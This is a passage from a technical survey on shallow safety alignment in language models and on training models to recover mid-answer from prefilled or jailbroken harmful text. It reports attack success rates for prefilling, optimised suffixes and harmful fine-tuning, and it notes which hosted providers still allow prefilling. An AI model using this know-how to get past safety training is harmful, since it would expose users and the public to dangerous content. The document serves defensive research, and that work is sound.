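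Young defines the harm horizon as the position after which the harm score is fully determined. Tokens beyond it contribute nothing to the harm gradient, but the KL term still penalises any departure from the base model there. Leaving the base model's behaviour unchanged on these tokens is therefore optimal under the developers' training objective, and better optimisation would not change that.

In practice the outcome is rarely settled so completely. For those cases Young defines harm information, which is the variance in expected harm that comes from the choice of token at a given position. The gradient from that position is at most proportional to the square root of its harm information. Over all positions, harm information adds up to the total variance of the harm score, so we can work out how it is divided in Model A. If we assume that refusal openings never lead to harm:

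- The first token carries 0.95² × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.0009.
- All later tokens together carry 0.001 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.00005.

The first token therefore accounts for 95% of the total. Suppose that before safety training the model opened by complying 72% of the time, with the same 0.95 for the tokens that follow. The harm rate would be 68%, close to that of Llama-2's base version. The later tokens would then have carried 0.72 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.034, which is 720 times as much as they carry after training. As the model learned to refuse at the start, it lost almost all of the signal that could have taught it to recover.

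This also shows a limit of the theorem. Model A turns back in 5% of the cases where it starts to comply, and reinforcement learning could build on those cases if training sampled enough of them. The gradient is exactly zero only if recovery never happens or doesn't affect the harm score. So the stronger conclusion, that standard training *cannot* produce deep alignment, depends on how completely the opening decides the outcome, and Young offers no experiments to settle this.

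A language model uses the same weights at every position, so adjusting them to change the first token may also accidentally change later predictions. Young proves that any such changes beyond the harm horizon are uncorrelated with harm, and predicts that a model could differ noticeably from its base version far into a harmful answer yet be no more likely to recover. To test this prediction, researchers would have to measure recovery as well as KL divergence.

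### Why later refusal tokens teach little

Missing states can't be the whole explanation. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on every token of a refusal, and refusals can be long. Qi and colleagues quote a 325-token refusal from Llama-2's chat version. It isn't obvious why the first few tokens should matter so much more than the rest.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to carry on with whatever it has begun. Formally, a base model has this property on a set of responses if, for every response y and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that

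π₀(next token of y | x, first t tokens of y) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c,

where π₀ is the base model. In other words, once a response is far enough along, the base model is almost certain of each following token. Lyu and colleagues assume that this holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers in safety data. The base models' behaviour after "I apologize, but I cannot" is one reason to think that something like it is true.

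Near-certainty weakens training in two ways. First, a token that the model already predicts confidently produces only a small gradient. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary and then converts the logits into probabilities. If it gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient of the training loss at that token's logit has size 1 − p. If a base model gives "I", the first word of a refusal, a probability of 0.05, the gradient has size 0.95. For a later token in the refusal that the model already predicts with probability 0.99, the gradient has size 0.01.

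Near-certain predictions hardly respond to small changes in the logits, so when training adjusts the weights to make responses more likely to open with "I", the predictions deep inside a response barely change. This matters most for harmful answers, because supervised fine-tuning on refusals never trains on them. If the base model was almost certain to continue a harmful answer, it will still be almost certain to do so after a modest amount of training on how to open a refusal.

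The theorem combines the two effects:

1. If the correct token has a probability above 1 − ε, the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits has a norm (a measure of its overall size) below √(2ε).
2. If the logits' own sensitivity to the weights is at most C, the sensitivity of the probabilities to the weights is below C√(2ε).
3. Each late token then contributes less than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε) to the gradient in supervised fine-tuning. In DPO, the gradient is a weighted difference between terms of this kind for the refusal and for the harmful answer, so a similar limit applies.
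4. A training step with learning rate η and a loss gradient of size g can make the model less certain at late positions, but only by a limited amount. The new ε is at most ε + C√(2ε)ηg + ½Bη²g², where B limits how sharply the probabilities curve as the weights change.
5. Repeating this over K steps keeps the late probabilities within a chosen distance of the base model's, provided that the learning rate is small enough.

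The result depends heavily on the condition in the last step. The permitted learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/K, so the total distance the weights can travel has a fixed limit however many steps there are. This limit makes it less surprising that late predictions change little. Lyu and colleagues also assume that training succeeds on the early tokens, and don't prove that it can do so within this limit. Their theorem is best read as applying to moderate fine-tuning with SFT or DPO, and it doesn't cover RLHF.

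### How certain real models are

The assumption of near-certainty is a larger problem. Lyu and colleagues checked it on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions that each came with a refusal and a harmful response. The probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both kinds of response, but it levelled off at around 0.5. The theorem needs it to be close to 1:

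| Probability of the correct token | Size of the push on its logit | Limit from step 1, √(2ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |

At a probability of 0.5, the limit is 1, which doesn't help because the norm of that matrix never exceeds 1 for any set of probabilities. An average probability of 0.5 also means an average push of 0.5 per token on the logit, which is not small, and a long refusal has hundreds of tokens. By this reasoning, the model should learn quite a lot from the later part of a refusal.

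Lyu and colleagues accept that the measurement supports only a "soft" version of their assumption. They point out that a probability of 0.5 for one exact token is high in ordinary prose, where many wordings would do equally well. This seems a reasonable defence. After "I cannot", a model may give similar probabilities to "help" and "assist" even when it is almost certain to refuse. Training on that word would mostly teach it which wording to prefer. If the examples use different words, their effects would also partly cancel, whereas nearly every example shifts the model's first-token prediction in the same direction.

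However, the theorem is about exact tokens, and the supervised fine-tuning loss treats a choice between synonyms like any other choice. To extend the argument to real models, one would have to show that the model is nearly certain of the *meaning* of what comes next, and that gradients from word choice have little effect on whether it refuses. For now, autoregressive consistency is a plausible mechanism with some evidence, and the proof covers a more extreme case than occurs in real models.

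Bach and colleagues propose a more general cause, that the training signal weakens over the course of the response. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that matter for them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes mainly to its own prediction. But this would be true of any text, so it can't explain by itself why some kinds of safety training affect tokens much later in the response than others do.

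### Training that reaches further into the answer

Several later projects changed models well beyond the first few tokens. *FalseReject* (2025) describes a dataset for reducing over-refusal, with answers that reason about each request in a structured way. Models fine-tuned on it still differed greatly from their base versions after the first five tokens, much more than the official chat versions did. They were trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so that method doesn't always produce shallow alignment. But the comparison used requests that models tend to wrongly refuse, so it gives little evidence of what these models would do in the middle of a harmful answer.

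*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe response is under the aligned model than under the unaligned one, as a difference in log probability. Between positions 20 and 100, the average difference was 3.3 with baseline training and 9.0 with staged training. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with baseline training and about 8,000 times less likely with staged training. The baseline figure is well above zero, so even that training had some effect this far into the response. The staged models also resisted prefilling better. The log probability differences don't show what the models would write instead.

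*SAVeR²* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning about safety. On safety prompts, the trained model's divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the reasoning and the final answer, while on general prompts it stayed low. Reasoning may help because it delays the decision. If a response starts by examining the request, the first few tokens no longer determine whether it will end in harm, and the model has more to learn from later tokens. Young's warning still applies, though, because sustained divergence does not measure recovery.

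A model may depend just as much on its decision to refuse or comply when it makes that decision before the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains models to write an explicit assessment and decision before they reply, instead of relying on a refusal opening. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, much as supplying an apology had changed the behaviour of Llama-2's base version. However, the training also made the reply itself somewhat more robust.

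These methods have not yet removed the weakness from widely available models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers and obtained harmful answers from all of them.

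## What recovery is and how examples of it are built

To withstand a prefilled opening, a model has to do something that ordinary refusal never requires, which is to change course partway through an answer. This is recovery, and it takes three steps:

1. The model registers the harm. Its internal processing has to differ between harmful and harmless text in a way that can influence the next token. (This implies no awareness. A smoke detector registers smoke in the same sense.)
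2. It stops, by choosing a token that breaks off the harmful text.
3. It takes a safe course and stays on it. It might refuse, give a harmless answer or simply end the response.

Any of these steps can fail. A model may write a warning and then give the instructions anyway, or apologise and then continue what it was writing.

A model that refuses at the start decides from the request alone, which may not contain enough information. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, use a test attack that disguises the request as unfinished code, so that its purpose becomes clear only as the model fills in the gaps. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, suggest that it may be easier for a model to judge an answer once part of it exists. If the model stops only then, however, some harmful text may already have reached the user.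 Standard safety training produces very little recovery. Yuan and colleagues ran 800 attack prompts on Meta's official chat version of Llama 3 8B and found refusal words in 480 answers. In 478 of those, the words came within the first five tokens.

Recovery also differs from an outside filter, a separate program that can detect harmful text and block it. A filter doesn't change the model's own behaviour, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filter out.

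### The basic recipe

The simplest way to train recovery is to use safety recovery examples, which Qi and colleagues introduced. Each example is built from a harmful request x, a harmful response h and a refusal r. The training text consists of x, the first k tokens of h, and all of r, in that order.

Half of the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it is a random whole number from 1 to 100, with each value equally likely. Training minimises

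0.2 × average of [−log π(r | x, h₁ … h_k)] + 0.8 × average of [−log π(y | x′)],

where x′ is an ordinary, harmless request and y is the answer to it. The second term is there to keep the model's behaviour on everyday requests from drifting.

Qi and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already safety-trained. They used 256 triplets, none of whose requests appeared in the later tests. The chat model generated the refusals and the answers to ordinary requests, and a copy that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply generated the harmful responses. Each training step combined 16 safety examples with 64 ordinary ones, so ten passes over the triplets took only 160 steps.

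Neither half of a recovery example is quite on-policy. An altered copy of the model writes the harmful prefix. The model itself writes the refusal, but in response to the request alone, so the refusal doesn't address the harmful text before it. The transition can be very abrupt. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a list of instructions breaks off in the middle of its first step and "I cannot fulfill your request" follows without a full stop between them. They acknowledge that the result is not coherent language.

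The abruptness probably helps, because a shallowly aligned model in the middle of a harmful sentence gives very little probability to "I cannot". The first word of the refusal therefore produces a large gradient in the kind of state that ordinary refusal training misses.

### Why the loss skips the harmful prefix

Suppose an assistant must never reveal the ending of a detective novel. A user asks who the murderer is, the forbidden answer begins "The gardener poisoned the tea", and k is 3. If we treat each word as one token, the recovery example looks like this:

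| Answer so far | Next token in the example | Does the loss count it? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | The | No |
| The | gardener | No |
| The gardener | poisoned | No |
| The gardener poisoned | I | Yes |
| The gardener poisoned I | can't | Yes |
| The gardener poisoned I can't | reveal | Yes |
| The gardener poisoned I can't reveal | endings | Yes |

Leaving tokens out of the loss is called masking. The model still reads the masked tokens as context for predicting the refusal, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them.

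Recovery training should raise the probability of the refusal given the prefix. Without the mask, it would also raise the probability of the prefix itself, teaching the model to begin forbidden answers. This effect could be strong, because if the model initially gives "The" a probability of 0.001 as the first word of its answer, the gradient at that token's logit has size 0.999, close to the maximum of 1. The model might learn to reveal the murderer and then apologise, and a test that only looked for a refusal somewhere in the answer would count this as a success. Yuan et al. and Zhang, Chi et al. also leave the harmful prefix out of their supervised losses for this reason.

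### What 256 examples achieved

The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after the extra training. An optimised suffix is a string found by automated search that an attacker appends to a request.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
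| Optimised suffix, a second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Many sampling settings, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The improvement against prefilling is very large for such a small amount of training. It also carried over to prefixes written by a different model, since the test prefixes came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the training prefixes from a version of Llama-2. The KL divergence from the base model also rose deep into harmful answers, so this training changed predictions for the later tokens, which standard training had barely affected. However, all the tested prefixes were shorter than the longest ones in training.

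The gains against suffixes were smaller. Qi and colleagues ran the search ten times and averaged the three most successful runs, so these figures describe a strong version of the attack. A suffix also stays in the prompt throughout the answer, and the recovery examples did not include such strings. Zhang, Chi and colleagues similarly found that suffixes produced more harmful answers than prefilling did when they tested their own recovery method. They suspect that the suffix itself, which usually looks like gibberish, puts the model in an unfamiliar state.

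Recovery examples made the safety training somewhat harder to remove. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original chat model. After fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, the rates were 2.1% and 23.4%.

### Training a refusal at every position

A recovery example contains only one switch from harmful text to refusal. Yuan and colleagues argue that this is too little practice, and their method, DeRTa (Decoupled Refusal Training), adds a second term to the loss:

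−log π(r | x, h₁ … h_k) − Σₜ log π("sorry" | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁).

The first term is the usual one, except that k can fall anywhere in the harmful response. The second term trains the model to write "sorry" next at every position in that response, so a 200-token response teaches it to stop at 200 different points. This term doesn't teach the rest of the refusal, but that is hardly necessary, since even base models usually decline once their answer opens with an apology.

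Yuan and colleagues trained base models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families on 3,000 harmful requests, with refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo and harmful responses from an altered Llama 3 8B. They also trained Llama 3 70B with each term separately, which shows what each contributes. People judged the answers to six attacks, including the one that disguises requests as code and another that strips out the formatting that normally marks where the assistant's answer begins:

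| Safety training for Llama 3 70B | Disguised as code | Formatting removed | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 95.0% | 70.6% |
| DPO with the same safety data | 87.5% | 85.0% | 60.9% |
| Recovery examples | 88.0% | 25.0% | 47.3% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| Both terms (DeRTa) | 21.5% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

Recovery examples worked well against attacks that had the model continue a text, but did nothing against requests disguised as code. Training at every position helped against both attacks. The DPO result suggests that including harmful responses in the data isn't enough by itself. Unlike the DPO objective, the "sorry" term can't be satisfied by changing only the first few tokens.

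Some refusals also came later in the response. In models trained with the "sorry" term, 22.3% of safe responses contained a refusal word after the 30th token. The models usually hadn't given the user part of the harmful instructions before refusing. When Yuan and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained any harmful step, DeRTa's average rate of harmful answers rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%.

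This objective trains the model to predict "sorry" at every position, whether or not the text has become harmful yet, so it could make the model refuse too readily. Over-refusal did rise sharply until the researchers added borderline examples.

### Discarding the unsafe text

If a model begins a harmful response and then refuses, the harmful opening stays on the user's screen. Zhang, Chi and colleagues instead add a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software shows the user only the text that follows. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer second attempt.

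The cut point also differs. With Qi's recipe, k might be 1, and the prefix might be as harmless as "Step". Zhang, Chi and colleagues draw random prefixes of a harmful answer until a safety classifier labels one unsafe, so the model learns to reset after text that contains some evidence of harm.

Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on the reset token and the safe answer that follows it, with the unsafe prefix masked. The second is DPO, with two kinds of preference pair:

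- An unsafe prefix followed by a reset and a safe answer is better than the complete unsafe answer.
- A complete safe answer is better than one that starts safely, resets and then becomes unsafe.

In the first kind, both answers begin with the same unsafe prefix, so the prefix's probability cancels out of the DPO objective and the loss depends only on what comes after the cut point. The model therefore can't reduce the loss just by lowering the probability of the harmful answer's first token, and no mask is needed.

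The second stage, DPO, was essential. On 1,033 harmful prompts without an attack, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 5.3% of the time after ordinary supervised training and 4.8% after supervised training with resets. The model trained with resets used them in only 0.2% of its responses. Even if every reset replaced an unsafe opening with a safe answer, this happened for at most about 4% of the model's unsafe openings (0.2 out of 5.0). After DPO with resets, the model reset in 49.9% of responses and gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% after ordinary DPO.

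After the supervised stage, which trained on unsafe prefixes from a public dataset, the model hardly ever reset when it produced unsafe text itself. This is an early sign that recovery learned from foreign prefixes may not transfer to the model's own text. But the DPO stage used the same source of prefixes and did much better, so foreign prefixes can't be the whole explanation. The reset rate of 49.9% is also far higher than the share of answers that would have been unsafe. Zhang, Chi and colleagues infer that the model sometimes resets after safe text, although it almost never reset on prompts unrelated to safety.

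Their attack results show that the third step of recovery can fail after the first two have succeeded:

| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Success without resets | Success with resets | Responses that contained a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| Optimised suffix | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Automatically rewritten prompt | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |

In the last row, the share of harmful answers and the share of responses with a reset add up to 121.5%, so at least 21.5% of responses contained a reset and still ended in a harmful answer. The attacker's prompt remains after the reset and can influence the second attempt as it did the first. Zhang, Chi and colleagues point out that a company running the model could avoid this by replacing whatever follows a reset with a fixed refusal.

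Starting over makes sense if the whole request is harmful, but *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that it is wasteful when one toxic phrase slips into pages of good text. In a follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), Sel, Keshava and colleagues train models to name the type of violation and then give a command to delete the last X tokens. To build examples, they take a good answer from the model they will train and insert a harmful passage at a plausible point. They then know how many tokens to delete, and the rest of the original answer serves as a correction in the model's own style.

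Sel and colleagues tested this with an attack that targets the middle of the answer. Against Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded 81% of the time with ordinary instruction training, 5% after supervised training on these examples, and 3% after further reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs. Deletion needs more precise judgement than a reset, because the model has to recognize where the harm began as well as that it is there.

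### Putting safety judgements into pre-training

All these methods add recovery after pre-training. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) add it during pre-training. They split the training text into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labels each segment as safe or unsafe. They insert the label after the segment as a "safety reflection". An unsafe label also names the type of harm and comes with a token that ends the text. The model thus learns to routinely judge what it has just written, and to stop if it judges the text unsafe. Fine-tuning then uses the same format.

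To find out which stage matters, Li and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and prefilled the first 20 characters of harmful answers:

| Where the reflections appear | Answers that showed some compliance |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pre-training only | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

Reflections in pre-training didn't help the finished model unless fine-tuning also included them, but using them in both stages worked better than using them in fine-tuning alone. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning mixture also contained recovery examples like Qi's, so the 64.2% in the first row suggests that such examples don't reliably protect a small model. However, Li's grader counted any sign of willingness to comply, so these figures will look worse than those of Qi and colleagues.

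Because the model writes out its judgement, researchers can see which step of recovery failed. Models that saw reflections only in fine-tuning mislabelled harmful text as safe more often than models that also saw them in pre-training. On a separate test of harmful responses, the fine-tuning-only models recognised 80.4%, compared with 91.2% for models that saw reflections in both stages. Pre-training on reflections seems to have particularly improved the first step, recognising harm. It also made the model less likely to stop writing reflections under attack.

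The spacing of reflections also matters, because a model that checks itself every 100 words can write up to 100 harmful words before it stops. In tests on a smaller model, compliance with prefilled openings was 21.2% with 100-word segments, 39.4% with 300-word segments and 33.0% with 1,000-word segments, so more frequent checks were not always safer.

The protection against harmful fine-tuning also depended on who controlled the model. The attack success rate was 7.0% when the provider mixed some of its own data into a customer's fine-tuning and prompted the model to begin with a reflection, compared with 79.5% without those two measures.

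### Harm that the model registers but does not act on

Recovery training may not need to teach all three steps. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) obtained refusals deep inside harmful answers without changing the model. They used the assistant header, a short run of formatting tokens that marks the start of a chat model's turn and normally appears once, before the answer.

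Their method pauses the answer at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It copies the text so far, adds the header again to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens there. If these contain a refusal, it ends the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and lets the answer continue.

In a second version, the software inserts the header, so the model writes nothing extra. The software then reads the activations at the header (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a token), and a linear classifier uses them to label the text as harmful or harmless. The researchers trained the classifier on activations from about 30,000 harmless and harmful conversations.

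They tested both versions on Google's Gemma-2-9B chat model with 500 harmful tokens prefilled, and compared them with other defences. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests:

| Defence | Refused or blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% |
| Training on recovery examples | 47.0–61.3% |
| Reinserted header, model writes on | 79.2–93.6% |
| Reinserted header, classifier reads activations | 99.7–100% |
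| Separate filter model from IBM | 95.6–99.6% |

The unmodified model almost never refused by itself, but it refused most of the time when the header was repeated. Its weights must therefore already enable it to refuse after harmful text, even though ordinary generation in the middle of an answer doesn't trigger this ability. The header may work because it makes the next token look like the start of a new answer, where safety training has its effect. The model also has more information than it did at the first header, because the state now includes 500 tokens of harmful text as well as the request.

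The classifier's near-perfect score is weaker evidence about the model itself. It shows that the activations contain enough information to identify harm, but the researchers had to train the classifier to extract it, and the model may not use it when choosing a token. As answers grew longer, harmful and harmless texts became harder to tell apart at the last ordinary token but easier to tell apart at the inserted header. The text contains the evidence of harm, and the header causes the model to gather it into a usable form, so these results don't establish that a model "knows" throughout a harmful answer that it is doing wrong.

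On this reading, recovery training has to make the model do mid-answer what it already does at the start of an answer. That would help explain how Qi and colleagues achieved so much with 256 examples, which seem too few to teach a model what harm is. The explanation won't fit every model equally well. A small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output often failed to refuse even with the header reinserted, although the classifier still detected the harm nearly every time. That model also lacked a reliable link between registering the harm and refusing.

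Any-Depth Alignment is partly recovery and partly an outside filter, because the judgement comes from the model's own processing but separate software enforces it. The classifier version adds about 25 milliseconds per check however long the answer is, while a filter model took nearly 500 milliseconds to read 10,000 tokens. But anyone who controls the software can switch this defence off, whereas trained recovery is part of the model's weights.

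Further fine-tuning can remove recovery that was trained into a model's weights. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues took a Gemma-2 model trained on recovery examples and fine-tuned it on ordinary, harmless instructions. After 50 steps, its refusal rate with 100 harmful tokens prefilled had fallen from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues reported greater durability, but they used a different model and tested it after fine-tuning without prefilled openings. A model can keep refusing at the start of a response while losing the ability to turn back later. The classifier still flagged more than 99% of the harmful prefixes after 1,000 steps of the same harmless fine-tuning, so the information about harm had survived even though the model no longer acted on it.

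## Which unsafe states the training has to cover

Every method of teaching recovery needs a supply of unsafe prefixes, and developers have mostly used whatever was easy to collect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, argue that earlier work neglected a basic question, namely which unsafe states a model should learn to recover from. They recommend the unsafe reasoning that the model produces itself. The case for this applies the theory of imitation learning to safety:

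1. In use, a model meets states that its training lacked.
2. Once it goes off course, it tends to stay off course.
3. A correction helps only in the state where the model learned it, or in very similar ones.
4. Unsafe text from other sources is very different from the model's own failures.
5. So training on such text will not fix those failures.

### New states, and staying off course

Nearly every state a language model reaches beyond the first few words is new, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prefixes of 20 tokens. Models handle most new text well, so a state missing from training matters only if it differs from the training states in a way that changes what the model does. It therefore makes more sense to compare kinds of state than exact texts. The kinds also change during training, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out. A model's range of possible failures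 shifts as its safety training progresses, so even a collection of its own failures goes out of date.

The evidence that models stay off course is good, but the strength of the effect varies a lot. Gemma-2-9B almost never recovered from a long harmful prefix, whereas Qwen3-4B usually stayed safe when it continued a much less safe model's reasoning. Length matters too. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of turning back at each sentence. It will turn back in only about 10% of ten-sentence answers, but in 63% of reasoning traces that run for a hundred sentences. (This assumes that the harmful text already written doesn't lower the chance, and it may well do so.)

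### How far a correction reaches

Correcting a lookup table in one state doesn't affect what it does in others, because it stores a separate action for each state. Teaching it what to do at one bend in the road, for example, doesn't change what it does anywhere else. Some of the worst-case results in imitation learning are about learners of this kind.

A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so a correction in one state also changes its behaviour in others. Let s be the state in which the model trains on a refusal r, let s′ be some other state, and write g(s) for the gradient of log π(r | s) with respect to the weights. To a first approximation, one training step with learning rate η changes the log probability of the refusal in the other state by

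η × g(s) · g(s′).

The dot product is positive if the two states require similar adjustments to the weights, zero if the adjustments have nothing in common, and negative if they conflict. It is always zero for two different states in a lookup table, but in a network it can be large even when the two texts share few words.

Qi and colleagues' recovery training on one model's prefixes also worked on another model's prefixes, which is some evidence that corrections transfer. One possible explanation is that such training mostly extends an existing ability to refuse.

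A network can learn to rely on the wrong cue, like the car in Spencer and colleagues' example that kept braking because it was already braking. If every unsafe prefix in the data comes from one unsafe model, that model's style predicts a refusal about as well as the harmful content does. A network that relied on the style would score very well on held-out examples from the same source but fail to recover from unsafe text it wrote itself.

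### How different foreign text is

Whether foreign text is far from a model's own failures is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how one measures distance. One measure is the probability that the model gives to the text. A model that nearly always refuses gives a low probability to any harmful opening, including those it occasionally writes, so the first token may be equally unlikely in its own harmful text and in foreign text. The probabilities of later tokens differ, because the model continues its own opening in its own style, while a foreign text may stay unlikely throughout.

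Suppose the model's own slip has one token with a probability of 0.001 and 19 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and a foreign prefix has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each. The foreign prefix is then about 190 billion times less likely than the slip.

The wording, however, may have little to do with recovery. Two sets of instructions for the same crime could use different words and still produce similar values in the activations that matter for recovery. A correction learned on one would then help with the other. "Foreign" openings also vary widely. One from last week's version of the model, or from another model trained on the same data, may be almost indistinguishable from the model's own writing, while a fixed template may look nothing like it.

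Zhang, Zhang and colleagues state that external prefixes inevitably deviate from the reasoning a model produces in use. As evidence, they report that models trained on their own failures did better than models trained on external prefixes. This result is consistent with a large difference between the two kinds of text but doesn't measure it.

The conclusion that foreign text will not fix the model's own failures therefore follows only if corrections stay strictly local and foreign text is very different from the model's own. The weaker conclusion that foreign text helps less as it becomes less like the model's own seems more reasonable, though experiments would have to measure how much less.

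### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

In driving, the expert is a person who can take over anywhere on the road and whose choices define correct behaviour. It isn't clear who the expert is for a language model. The corrections may come from people, from another model, or from the same model as it behaves at the start of an answer. In reinforcement learning there may be no expert, only a grader that scores the result.

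Corrections are much easier to produce for text than for driving. A refusal is acceptable after almost any harmful passage, so developers can attach one without consulting anyone. Finding the unsafe states is harder, because language models rarely make these mistakes. DAgger was designed for nearly the opposite situation, in which a half-trained driver makes many mistakes and the expert has little time to correct them.

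The theory also adds up a penalty for every step, but harm doesn't accumulate so evenly. One sentence may contain everything dangerous in a long answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reward a model for a safe final answer to a harmful request and for a helpful, safe answer to a harmless one, even if the reasoning before it was unsafe. This is sensible only if nobody else can read the reasoning. Developers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, whereas DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* returns it as text.

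Refusing partway through a response doesn't undo the harm from what the user has already read, whereas a car that gets back into its lane has usually undone its mistake. If the first harmful sentence causes most of the harm, the recoverability limit u in the linear bound is large no matter how promptly the model refuses. Recovery is worth more when the harm builds up gradually, or when the unsafe text is still in private reasoning. It is also worth more after actions an agent can reverse, such as deleting a file that has a backup, than after ones it can't, such as sending an email.

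### Four ways into an unsafe state

The states that training has to cover depend on how the model gets into trouble.

| Route | Who writes the unsafe text | Training states that match it best |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck in sampling | The model, after an ordinary request | The model's own failures on ordinary requests |
| Jailbreak prompt | The model, after a request designed to get around its safety training | The model's own failures on such requests |
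| Long agent run | The model, with tool outputs in between | The model's own failures in similar runs |
| Prefilling | Somebody else | Unsafe text from many outside sources |

The case for using the model's own text is strongest for unsafe states that the model reaches through unlucky sampling, because these states come from its own distribution by definition. They are also the hardest to collect, because they are so rare.

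With a jailbreak prompt, the model still writes the unsafe text itself, but the prompt is also part of the state. Failures collected on plain requests, though written by the model, may therefore miss some of the states that jailbreaks produce. They can still help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained models on plain harmful requests, and these models did better on jailbreak prompts than models trained on foreign prefixes. But attackers can study the finished model and adapt their prompts to it, so no fixed collection can cover jailbreaks for long.

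Agents, models that use tools over many turns, most closely resemble the driving problem. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's state as the task, all the agent's earlier actions and everything the environment sent back. If a programming agent edits the wrong file, the edit affects the test results it reads next, and a single early mistake can make the whole run fail.

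One training method randomly picks either a small student model or a larger teacher to act at each turn, and picks the teacher less often as training goes on. Whichever model acts, the student learns from the action the teacher would take. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a student with 8 billion parameters trained this way solved 29.8%, compared with 26.2% when the student acted alone during training and the teacher only supervised.

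Li, Qiang and colleagues explain that a weak student acting alone often fails early, which leaves the teacher supervising runs that are already lost. A beginner's own states can therefore be a poor guide to the states it will reach once it is competent. The two methods also used different training objectives, so the gap between them may not come entirely from the states. The test measured success at fixing software, so it doesn't show whether the same mixture would teach an agent to abandon a harmful course of action.

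Ordinary use can also put one model's text into another's state, without any attacker. If a developer switches a conversation from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, the new model can read the old one's reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Training should therefore cover states that contain text from a closely related model.

Prefilling attacks are a reason to train on text the model did not write, because the model must recover from such text when attacked. A model trained only on its own mistakes may not have seen the relevant states. The developer still has to choose which foreign text to use, because an attacker can vary the source, style and length of the prefix.

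### Which providers still allow prefilling

Anyone can prefill a model that they run themselves, but for a hosted model it depends on the provider, and providers now differ widely.

Anthropic once recommended prefilling, but Claude 4.6 and all later models do not support it, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 return an error if a developer tries it. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes one exception. If a Claude model refuses a request partway through an answer, the developer can send the partial answer to an approved fallback model, which continues from there. The text must be what the first model wrote, and the permission lasts five minutes. An attacker therefore cannot use the exception to insert his own text, but the fallback model still starts in the middle of another model's answer, just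 after a refusal.

Anthropic has also limited changes to earlier parts of a conversation. On its newest models, a developer who edits previous messages can't send back the reasoning that followed them, though the conversation can continue without it. Anthropic says the limit is meant to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, so any benefit for safety recovery would be a side effect.

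Google also seems to be preventing developers from prefilling a model's answer. The vendor EvoLink (2026) reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, both released in July 2026, reject any request that ends with a model turn, and that Google will apply this rule to later models. On OpenAI's developer forum, a reply in *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message* says that OpenAI's models always begin a new message instead of continuing a partial one, but this is not an official statement. Developers can still supply complete earlier messages in the assistant's name, and OpenAI's *Cancel a response* notes that the system presumes the model wrote them. Text the model didn't write can therefore become part of its state even when developers can't prefill its next answer.

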